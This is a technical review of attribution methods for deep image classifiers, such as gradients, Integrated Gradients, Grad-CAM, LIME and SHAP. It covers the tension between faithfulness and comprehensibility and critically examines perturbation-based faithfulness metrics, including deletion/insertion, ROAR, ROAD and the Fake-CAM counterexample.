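# Faithfulness and Comprehensibility in Explanations of Deep Networks: How They Are Measured and Why They Conflict

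## What explanations of deep networks are, and the two demands made on them

An explanation of a deep network is an account of why the trained network gave a particular output. Deep networks classify photographs, read medical scans and assess credit, often more accurately than older statistical methods, but they give answers without reasons. Researchers have therefore built many procedures that supply reasons afterwards, usually as a picture or a short list marking the parts of the input that mattered. People want these explanations to be faithful, meaning that they describe what the network actually used, and comprehensible, meaning that a person can understand and use them. These demands often conflict, and much of the research concerns how to measure each one and how much of one a method has to give up to get more of the other.

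### Why the parameters cannot simply be read

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel or three if the picture is in colour, and returns a score for each class it can recognise. The class with the highest score is its answer. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used a network trained on 1.2 million photographs to score 1,000 classes. A network has layers of units between its input and output. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, adds a constant and applies a non-linear function, commonly the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and constants, which are called the network's parameters.

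Anyone with the file can print every parameter. For a linear model that would be enough, because if the score is $w \cdot x + b$, the weight on a pixel gives that pixel's importance in every image. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on the values of many others. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the example of ships, where the wheelhouse is the main evidence in one photograph and the sails or the bow in another. No weight in the file is labelled "sails", and the middle layers compute features that nobody designed. Weld and Bansal (2018) write in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* that "we do not know what those hidden features denote". Making the network shallower is not an easy solution, because the long chain of non-linear functions is a large part of why these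 networks work so well, as Camburu (2020) points out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*.

Replacing a deep network with a simpler model may lose little accuracy on simple problems, but it usually loses a lot on images, sound and text. Alternatively, a separate procedure can produce a post-hoc explanation after training, without changing the network. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) report in their survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, that most existing techniques are post-hoc, and warn that such explanations may not reflect the true basis of the prediction.

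### Attribution maps and how methods compute them

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, gave a classifier a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat and computed the evidence for "tiger cat". The result was a coloured overlay, red over the cat and cool elsewhere. When they computed the evidence for "boxer" in the same picture, the red moved to the dog. An overlay like this is an attribution map (also called a heatmap or saliency map), which gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one output. Each map applies only to one picture and one class score.

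The oldest way to get the scores is the plain gradient, which requires the image, a class and access to the network's internals. Simonyan and colleagues approximated the network near the image with a linear function and read off its weights. Those weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel, and a single backward pass through the network computes them all. The map shows their absolute size, so a bright pixel is one where a small change would move the class score a lot. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches this method but notes that the raw maps tend to be noisy. The SmoothGrad method (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, *SmoothGrad*, 2017) reduces the noise in the map by making perhaps fifty copies of the image, adding random noise to each, computing a gradient map for every copy and averaging the maps.

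Gradients have a deeper flaw, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show with a network of one input and one ReLU, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and after that it is flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the plain gradient gives $x$ no credit, although $x$ is the only input there is. The cure is to compare the input with a baseline, a neutral reference such as an all-black image. Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the image $x$ and adds up the gradients met on the way:

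$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores $a_i$ add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the change in output from the baseline to the image. In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, $x$ now gets a score of 1, the full change in output.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, which makes the same kind of comparison in one backward pass by comparing each unit's activation with its activation on the reference input. Its scores also add up to the change in output. With either method, the user has to choose the reference, and the choice affects the scores. With a black baseline, for example, black pixels get no credit because they match the baseline, even when the object in the picture is a black ball on a white background.

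Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a network's output score for an image among the image's pixels. It works backwards from the score, with each unit dividing its share among the units that feed it, until the whole score has been distributed over the pixels. This method overlaps with gradient-based ones. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the original propagation rules give the gradient multiplied by the input, up to a scaling factor.

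Grad-CAM, the method behind the cat and dog picture, loses fine detail. It uses a late layer of the network, which outputs a stack of small grids, each recording where in the image a learned pattern occurs. For each grid, it averages the gradient of the class score to get a weight, then takes the weighted sum of the grids and keeps only the positive values. The grids were 14 by 14 in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, so the map is a soft blob over the cat when enlarged to the size of the image. The map locates the cat well enough but cannot show whether the stripes or the ears led the network to classify it as a *tiger* cat.

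Other methods need no access to the network's internals. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which cuts the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random subsets of them and records the network's score each time. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving the least altered copies the most influence, and outputs the few patches with the largest weights in that model. The linear model is a surrogate, a simpler function that stands in for the network near this one image, and LIME chooses it by balancing accuracy against simplicity. Shapley values also involve switching features on and off. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when that feature is switched from its reference value to its actual value, over every possible order of switching the features. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and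 too many orders to try, so practical methods approximate the values. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought several earlier methods into one such framework, SHAP, and proved that within it only one way of assigning the scores has a certain set of desirable properties.

### What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model". A faithful explanation must match the network's reasoning even when that reasoning is wrong. If a network identifies huskies by the snow behind them, a faithful explanation marks the snow. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgement and even correct labels. A person who could tell by looking whether an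 explanation matched the network would already understand the network and would not need the explanation.

The definition is hard to apply because nobody has a list of the network's true reasons to compare an explanation against. There may not always be a single such list. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero for both, and the inputs are 1 and 3. The output is 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it alone set the value. Shapley values give each input half the credit, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have been raised from the baseline. Both sets of scores add up to the output, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one to the other "seems somewhat subjective". Camburu similarly argues that a network's prediction often has more than one true explanation in terms of input features, and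 that popular methods differ, without acknowledgement, in which one they target.

Faithfulness is better treated as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue. They reason that any explanation short of the whole model is an approximation, so it will be wrong on some inputs, and a critic who looks for those inputs will find them. They ask instead whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given task or region of inputs.

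### Three meanings of "comprehensible"

Comprehensibility is how well a person can understand and use an explanation, and researchers have measured at least three different things under that term.

Low complexity is the easiest property to measure, because a proxy for it can be computed from the explanation alone. Examples are the number of patches in a LIME explanation and the entropy of a map's scores, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over all the pixels. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines complexity as the mental effort needed to understand an explanation, but observes that the formulas in use all measure some notion of size.

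An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what experts or other evidence would lead us to expect. For example, a map for "cat" that covers the cat is plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg use the word slightly differently, to mean how convincing an explanation is to people. The two senses go together because people are convinced by explanations that match their expectations.

The last meaning is usefulness, which is whether the explanation lets somebody do something they could not do before. Weld and Bansal propose a demanding version, in which a model is intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how changing a feature will change the output. Whether an explanation is useful depends on the person. A machine learning engineer may read a small probabilistic network without trouble, as Ribeiro and colleagues remark, while a layperson does better with a few weighted features.

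A map with a single bright pixel has almost no complexity, but people may learn nothing from it. Selvaraju and colleagues report a case where an unwelcome map was useful. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search, and the Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so the network had learned to sort by gender. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

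An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heatmaps highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though none of the heatmaps shows what the classifier used.

### A plausible map that is unfaithful, and the reverse

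Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. On a photo of a bird, its crisp maps trace the bird's outline, and most people would take them for a sensible explanation of why the network classified the photo as a bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested the method by replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and recomputing the map at each step. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the Guided Backpropagation map did not, even after all the learned weights had been replaced. It resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training.

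*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) treats the original comparison as possibly confounded. On tasks built to remove the confounding, Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients do equally well, so the criticism of Guided Backpropagation may be too harsh as a general verdict. It still holds for the original photographs, because a map that stays the same after the learned weights are removed cannot be evidence of what those weights did, even if it looks good.

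The opposite case comes from a widely used collection of labelled photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied relevance propagation to a classifier that recognised horses very well. For some pictures, the map highlighted not the horse but a small tag in the bottom left corner naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, and nobody had noticed. The map is absurd as an account of what makes a horse a horse, but it was correct about the classifier. Cutting out the tag sharply weakened the "horse" decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

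That classifier was an older design. The deep network trained on the same pictures relied on the horse and rider to recognise horses, but for aeroplanes it used the padding added at the image borders to make the picture square, and changing that padding strongly changed its output. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports that the corner tag had high relevance for "horse" in a deep network of another design trained on the same collection. Nobody could have worked out what each of these networks depended on from the task or the accuracy figures.

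### The conflict, and the harm in a readable mistake

Weld and Bansal write that a good explanation is both easy to understand and faithful, and that these criteria "almost always conflict". A complete trace of one prediction by a network with millions of units would be accurate but far too long for anyone to follow, and any shorter version would leave out something the network did. Two years earlier, Ribeiro and colleagues had similarly observed that an explanation can seldom be completely faithful unless it is the full description of the model.

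The argument holds at the extremes, but every practical method falls between them. All attribution maps leave out nearly everything, and nothing in the argument implies that the simpler of two maps must be less faithful. Selvaraju and colleagues also assert the trade-off, yet they report that a version of Grad-CAM beat Guided Backpropagation on both counts. People could tell which of two objects the map was explaining 61% of the time, against 44% for Guided Backpropagation. The map also agreed better with the changes in the model's score when experimenters masked patches of the image (a rank correlation of 0.26 against 0.17). Both correlations are low, which leaves room for a method to improve in either faithfulness or comprehensibility without getting worse in the other.

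An unfaithful explanation is more worrying when it is readable, because readable explanations change what people do. People mostly ignore an unreadable one and rely on the prediction alone. Weld and Bansal cite the psychologist Derek Koehler's finding that simply presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim more likely to be true, and other experiments in which people preferred a simple explanation to a more probable complicated one. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge has no reason to look further, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst case.

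A model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia had learned that a history of asthma *lowers* the risk. Asthmatic patients in the hospital records did die less often, apparently because they got quicker and more aggressive treatment. The researchers caught the error because the model was simple enough for them to inspect every term. If it had been a deep network with a post-hoc explanation that listed a patient's age but left out the asthma, a doctor would have found nothing in the explanation to object to and might have sent the patient home.

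## Scoring faithfulness by changing the input

Most numerical scores for faithfulness are based on the idea of a perturbation test, which alters part of the input, reruns the network, and compares the change in output with the change expected from the explanation. For example, anyone able to rerun the pneumonia model could have found out that it relied on asthma without reading its parameters, by switching the asthma entry in one patient's record from yes to no and checking whether the predicted risk changed. If the risk changed a lot and the explanation left out asthma, the explanation was unfaithful.

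A tester can alter a yes-or-no input by switching it to the other value. A patch of pixels has no opposite value, so the tester must choose a replacement, and much of the trouble with these scores comes from that choice.

### Comparing scores with drops in output

Faithfulness correlation, as Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define it, takes a map and asks whether its scores predict the effect of removing features. The tester fixes a subset size, picks a random subset $S$ of that size and adds up the scores of the features in it. Then the tester sets those features to a baseline, reruns the network and records how far the output drops. After many random subsets there are two columns of numbers, and the score is the correlation between them:

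$$\mu_F(f, g; x) = \operatorname*{corr}_{S}\left(\sum_{i \in S} g(f,x)_i,\;\; f(x) - f\big(x_{[x_S = \bar{x}_S]}\big)\right)$$

Here $g(f,x)_i$ is the map's score for feature $i$, and $x_{[x_S = \bar{x}_S]}$ is the input with the features in $S$ replaced by their baseline values. A result of 1 means the drops increase linearly with the summed scores, and 0 means the two have no linear relation.

There are too many possible subsets to test them all, and Bhatt and colleagues warn that a random sample may give an inaccurate estimate. Samples are still small; for example, *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses 100 random subsets for each colour image, each containing 7,526 of the image's 150,528 numbers, or about 5%.

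Correlation also ignores the size of the scores. Doubling every score in a map leaves the result unchanged. So does adding the same constant to every score, because all the subsets have equal size and every sum goes up by the same amount. A squared error does register such changes, and Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, had already used one to replace an earlier version of the correlation. They call their measure infidelity, and lower is better:

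$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\Big(I^{T}\Phi(f,x) - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\Big)^2\right]$$

The vector $I$ is the amount subtracted from the input, which the tester draws at random from a chosen distribution. The scores $\Phi$ are per unit of change, like a gradient, so multiplying them by $I$ gives the predicted drop in the network's output. The other term is the actual drop.

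Yeh and colleagues worked out which explanation has the lowest infidelity for various choices of the perturbation $I$. If $I$ is a tiny change to one feature at a time, the plain gradient is best. If $I$ sets each feature to zero in turn, the best is occlusion, which records how much the output drops when each feature is blanked. Shapley values are best under one particular distribution over random subsets of features. The choice of perturbation therefore largely determines which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues see this as a strength, since it puts many methods in one framework and lets people design new ones for the changes they care about. That is reasonable, but we learn little from a low infidelity unless we know which changes the tester chose.

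The test is nearly uninformative if $I$ is always the full difference between the image and one fixed baseline. Any method whose contributions add up to the total change in output, such as Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT, then gets a perfect result. Randomly shuffling those contributions among the pixels would not change the total. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, lists this sum among several "inequivalent" ways researchers have measured faithfulness, and notes that methods designed to satisfy it pass trivially.

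For images, Yeh and colleagues recommend removing square patches. They argue that removing scattered pixels loses very little information because the neighbours that remain show roughly what was there. The same objection applies to faithfulness correlation when the random 5% consists of scattered single pixels.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018, became the most popular tests for image classifiers. Both rank the areas of an image by their scores on the map. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) describes the steps. For deletion, the tester blacks out the area with the highest score on the map, runs the network and records the score of the class it originally predicted. The tester repeats this with the next-highest area until the whole image is black,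 then plots the class score against the fraction of the image removed. The result of the test is the area under this curve. If the highest scores on the map mark the evidence the network used, the curve falls early and the area under it is small.

In the insertion test, the tester starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the sharp pixels in order from highest to lowest score on the map. A good map raises the class score quickly, so here a larger area under the curve is better.

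An older measure from the same family, the area over the perturbation curve, averages the drop in output over a fixed number of removals. Testers run it in two orders, removing either the most or the least relevant pixels first. If the map is good, the output should drop sharply in the first case and stay almost unchanged for as long as possible in the second.

These curves have practical advantages over the correlation. They don't require random sampling of subsets, and the tester can inspect the half-deleted images. But like the correlation, they depend on what replaces the deleted pixels.

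### When the baseline hides the evidence

Consider a network that looks at only two patches of a picture, with brightness $x_1$ and $x_2$ running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Its output is

$$f(x) = 0.8\,(1 - x_1) + 0.2\,x_2$$

so it responds mainly to darkness in the first patch and slightly to brightness in the second. In our picture the first patch is black and the second is white, which gives the maximum output of 1. A faithful map should put most of the credit on the dark patch. The drops in output, however, depend on the replacement value:

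| Replacement value | Drop from replacing the dark patch | Drop from replacing the bright patch |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | 0.2 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| White (1) | 0.8 | 0 |

With a black baseline, "removing" the dark patch paints black over black, so the output doesn't change, and a tester who trusts the result will conclude that the patch driving the decision is irrelevant. The deletion curve has the same problem. As the tester removes the patches, the outputs are 1, 1 and 0.8 for a map that correctly ranks the dark patch first, and 1, 0.8 and 0.8 for a map that wrongly ranks it last. The wrong map scores better because the area under its curve is smaller.

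Grey works better in this picture only because neither patch is grey. Any single replacement colour leaves areas of that colour unchanged. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* fills the holes with the average colour of the training images to avoid a more specific problem with black. A deletion test that uses black can't detect the importance of black areas, and neither can Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, so the two would agree even where those areas matter.

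The choice of baseline matters even for a linear model, where each feature's effect is easy to read. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the gradient multiplied by the input get the best possible deletion scores when the baseline is zero. If the tester adds uniform random noise to the features instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad get the best scores. Setting feature $i$ to zero changes the output by $w_i x_i$, so a good ranking must take account of the feature's value. Adding noise changes the output by $w_i$ times the noise, so only the weight matters. The first ranking correctly measures what each feature's present value contributed, and the second how sensitive the output is to each feature, so readers need to know the baseline to interpret a deletion score.

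Nobody can derive the best ranking for a deep network, but the instability remains. Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods by deletion on a common image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The order of the methods changed so much with the baseline that somebody could choose a baseline to favour a particular method.

### Pictures unlike anything in training

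Even if the replacement colour hides nothing, the network was not trained on photographs with missing pixels. If its output changes sharply, the cause may be the loss of evidence or just the unfamiliar kind of picture. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal pictures fell from about 77% to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the information needed for the task was still there, but the original network could not use it.

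Their remedy is to retrain, which gives the test its name, ROAR (remove and retrain). The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-scoring 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour, and do the same at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each damaged collection and measure their test accuracy.

If accuracy falls sharply, the method found pixels that carried real information. For comparison, Hooker and colleagues also removed pixels at random and with an edge detector, neither of which depends on the network. On three large image collections, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random removal. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single map. Only VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy maps, and SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages their squares,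 clearly beat random removal.

This was a severe result for the popular methods, but ROAR does not quite measure faithfulness as defined, because it tests new networks that can learn to use evidence the original network did not use. Suppose a faithful map marks the corner tag that the horse classifier relied on. If the tag is removed from every picture, the retrained network will learn to recognise horses, so accuracy will hardly fall and the map will score poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks differ and that redundant features can delay the fall in accuracy. They reply that testing at several levels of removal should reveal a sudden drop when the last copy of the information is removed. They add that when accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too, which makes a good result stronger evidence than a bad one.

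ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. This let them evaluate each method, but not any individual map.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another fault in that the holes themselves carry information. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and the tester blanks it out. The retrained network can still get every answer right from the position of the hole, so the good map looks useless. To test the effect in practice, they trained a network on only the outlines of the removed regions, using CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one trained on the full pictures.

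Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the holes hard to spot. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

When neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves their equations together, then adds a little random noise to hide the regularity. The network processes the filled-in pictures more like natural ones, so ROAD tests the original network without retraining it. This takes about 1% as long as ROAR.

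Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, removing the most relevant pixels first and then the least relevant first. With a fixed replacement colour, the rank correlation between the two orders was about zero. With the new filling, it was about 0.6, with or without retraining. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely (0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders), so they argue that retraining can be left out. These results are good evidence that the leak had caused much of the disagreement, but weaker evidence that the new rankings are right. Two procedures can agree and share an error, and all eight methods were variants of two, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation.

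### Checks that need no replacement value

Some tests avoid the baseline problem by leaving the image alone. One, which Guided Backpropagation failed, involves randomising a network's weights and recomputing the map. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues also ran a second version, in which they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing about what the pictures show and does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network. The maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM did change substantially, but Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

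The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the maps were compared. After the researchers randomised many layers of an ImageNet network, the outline of the photographed bird was still visible in the map, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their scores stayed similar. But when the comparison included the scores' signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the input, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradients are noise, and a viewer could easily mistake the map for a sensible explanation.

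A method that fails these checks on a given task cannot help anyone debug the network on that task, but a method that passes them may still explain nothing. For example, a method could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and print the numbers as a map. The map would change completely whenever the weights changed, so the method would pass both checks.

Researchers can also build a network for which part of the correct explanation is known. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) uses an image classifier built so that roughly the bottom quarter of the picture cannot affect its output. A faithful map must be blank there. On two sets of images, Grad-CAM and all the related class activation mapping (CAM) methods tested, except HiResCAM, highlighted this region to some extent. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over a whole grid, so it can highlight places where a pattern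 occurs but has no influence. I find this kind of evidence more convincing than any deletion score because it doesn't depend on the choice of a replacement value. However, it covers only one kind of mistake in one specially built network, and a map that passes this test can still be wrong about the rest of the image.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, compare real inputs with each other. Their example is a network that recognises landscapes and explains the answer "savannah" with "contains a zebra". The explanation is *consistent* if other images that receive the same explanation also receive the answer "savannah". It is *sufficient* if every image with a zebra in it gets that answer, including images for which the network's explanation mentions something else. Both measures are probabilities over the images the system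 will meet in use, so they don't require artificial images with parts removed.

This works much better for short rules than for heatmaps. Two photographs will almost never have the same heatmap, which leaves nothing to compare, and Dasgupta and colleagues prove that verification is impossible unless inputs share explanations to some extent. It is also unclear when a heatmap made for one image "applies" to another. SHAP scores add up to the output minus a constant, so inputs with identical scores must have identical outputs, which makes SHAP perfectly consistent by arithmetic alone.

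### Unreliable rankings

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) checked whether the scores give repeatable results, as one would check a psychological test. They used one CIFAR-10 network and compared four attribution methods with an edge detector, which should rank last.

When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the gradient multiplied by the input ranked first if pixels were replaced with the average colour, and SHAP ranked first if they were replaced with a random colour. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the ranking reversed. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a propagation method, did best, and the gradient multiplied by the input came last.

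Tomsett and colleagues offer two reasons. The first is that the edge detector gives low scores to large areas of flat colour. Painting those areas with an average colour removes little useful information, so the edge detector does well when the lowest-scoring pixels are removed first. Painting the pixels along an edge with a uniform colour changes the edge's contrast but not its shape, so the network can still detect it. The second reason is that SHAP and the gradient multiplied by the input give some pixels negative scores, marking them as evidence against the class, and the test removed those pixels first. On images that the network classified with high confidence, this made the two methods look worse than random.

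They also used Krippendorff's alpha to check whether the methods ranked the same from image to image. Alpha is 1 when every image gives the same ranking and 0 when the agreement is no better than chance. People who use this statistic often regard values under 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, but the edge detector had inflated it by consistently scoring poorly, and without the edge detector the highest was 0.37. So an average over 10,000 images may show clearly that one method beats another but give little idea which has the more faithful map for a single image, and people usually look at explanations one image at a time.

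Tomsett and colleagues say that their results come from a single model and illustrate that the scores *can* be unreliable. ROAD later partly resolved the disagreement between removal orders, but it did not address the variation between images because it compares methods over a whole collection.

### What deletion and insertion ignore

Deletion and insertion use a map only to decide the order in which to remove or add parts of the image. Gomez and colleagues took one map for a picture of a bird and made four versions by stretching its values without changing their order. One version highlighted much of the picture, and another highlighted only a small spot. A viewer would draw different conclusions from them, but all four have the same deletion and insertion scores.

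Gomez and colleagues proposed correlating each area's score with the change in output when that area is removed or restored. An area twice as bright on the map as another should have twice the effect. For five post-hoc methods on a bird classifier, the correlation was between 0.32 and 0.57 during deletion. During insertion it was between −0.12 and −0.04, so brightness was almost unrelated to the size of the effect. Gomez and colleagues do not conclude that the methods are bad, since none was designed to have this property. Their measure also still relies on altered images that differ from normal ones. When they plotted the network's internal representations, images with 40% of their area masked already lay far from normal images.

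Infidelity would distinguish the four bird maps because it uses the values of the scores. Faithfulness correlation generally would too, unless the maps differed only by a constant factor or shift. Combining a ranking test with a test that uses the values therefore covers more than either test alone.

### A useless map that wins

A deliberately wrong map exposed a weakness in two scores that many papers on CAM methods reported, average drop and average increase. To compute them, the tester multiplies the image by the map, so that the network receives only the highlighted parts. Average drop is the average percentage by which the class score falls, and average increase is the percentage of images for which it rises. Both scores are based on the idea that a good map keeps everything the network needs.

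A map that highlights *everything* also keeps everything that the network needs. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, built such a map and named it Fake-CAM. It has the value 1 at every position except the top left corner, where it is 0, and it is the same for every image. On VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, and all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, they obtained these results:

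| Map | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 11.12 | 19.56 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 8.82 | 36.60 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 9.52 | 47.00 |
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 32.87 | 35.70 |

Fake-CAM had the best average drop on all six networks in the experiment, but Score-CAM, a CAM method that works without gradients, had a better average increase on two of the larger networks. Fake-CAM ranked last on deletion for every network, because a map that is the same nearly everywhere gives no useful order in which to remove parts of the input. Insertion was less dependable, ranking Fake-CAM last on five networks but well above Grad-CAM on VGG-16.

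Poppi and colleagues responded with a combined score, the harmonic mean of three quantities. The first is average drop, inverted so that higher is better. The second is coherency, which measures how similar the map stays when the method runs again on the highlighted part alone. The third is low complexity, measured by how little of the image the map highlights. A harmonic mean is close to zero whenever any of its parts is, and Fake-CAM highlights almost the whole image, so it scores 0.01, compared with 81.66 for Score-CAM.

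The combined score rules out Fake-CAM, but it does so by rewarding small maps as well as faithful ones. If a network uses the whole image, a faithful map will be large and will score worse. The combined score also can't be used to study whether simpler maps are less faithful, because it already counts simplicity in a map's favor. I would rather drop the faulty scores and report complexity separately. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which proposes a new CAM method, leaves out average drop and average increase, citing a 2024 critique by Zhang and colleagues. It keeps deletion and insertion but describes them as imperfect, since they too show the network kinds of images it has never seen.

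### Benchmarks and repairs in 2025 and 2026

Deletion and insertion are still the usual tests, but researchers now choose the settings more carefully. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages every score over black, average-colour and blurred replacements, and also reports insertion minus deletion. Averaging only partly solves the problem. In the two-patch example, averaging the black and grey rows gives a drop of 0.2 for the dark patch and 0.15 for the bright one. The order is right again, but the dark patch appears only slightly more important when it should be four times as important. Other settings matter too, such as patch size and which class's score the tester follows, as *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes in a study of breast MRI.

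Picard and colleagues looked for a better baseline to replace the removed region. They argue that a good baseline should remove the region's information and leave an image that is not unusual for the network. None of the existing baselines they tried did both well, and using a model to fill the region with plausible content did not fully solve the problem either. They also tested the network on images made up entirely of a baseline, which should not favor any class. For most baselines, the network still predicted a class with high confidence.

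They found that rankings by insertion were much steadier than rankings by deletion across 11 baselines. This is because insertion begins with a completely replaced picture, and about 80% of its score accumulates while the picture is still far from anything in the training data. The maps that score well get the network out of this abnormal state in the fewest steps, so insertion's steadiness counts less in its favour than it normally would. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), a benchmark for networks that label regions of an image, similarly found that insertion ranks methods differently from deletion and tends to favour broader maps. Its researchers decided against using insertion as the only criterion.

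Picard and colleagues propose computing a separate replacement image for each network. They adjust the image's pixels until the network's last layer before the output has no activation, while keeping the image reasonably normal for that network. This gives a better compromise between the two requirements than the existing baselines. But because the replacement depends on the network, laboratories testing different networks no longer replace the removed parts of the input with the same content.

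Another solution is to change the network. Hooker and colleagues had observed that a replacement value is uninformative only if the network has learned to treat it as uninformative. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that the scores predict the effects of the alterations and that the alterations be ones that appeared in the model's training or that it was explicitly prepared for. This seems to me the cleanest solution for anyone training a new model, but it does not help explain a network that someone else has already trained without such preparation, which is the usual situation for post-hoc methods.

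Some researchers have begun to optimise the scores directly. *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) describes a program that searches for new CAM formulas to maximise whichever score the user selects. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) train a second network to produce maps with the largest possible area under the insertion curve. They argue that if we want a large area, we should optimise for it directly rather than hope a heuristic achieves it. Their maps had higher faithfulness scores on average than those of competing methods and passed the weight randomisation check. They acknowledge the assumption in their title, writing that verifying attribution maps "is still an open research question".

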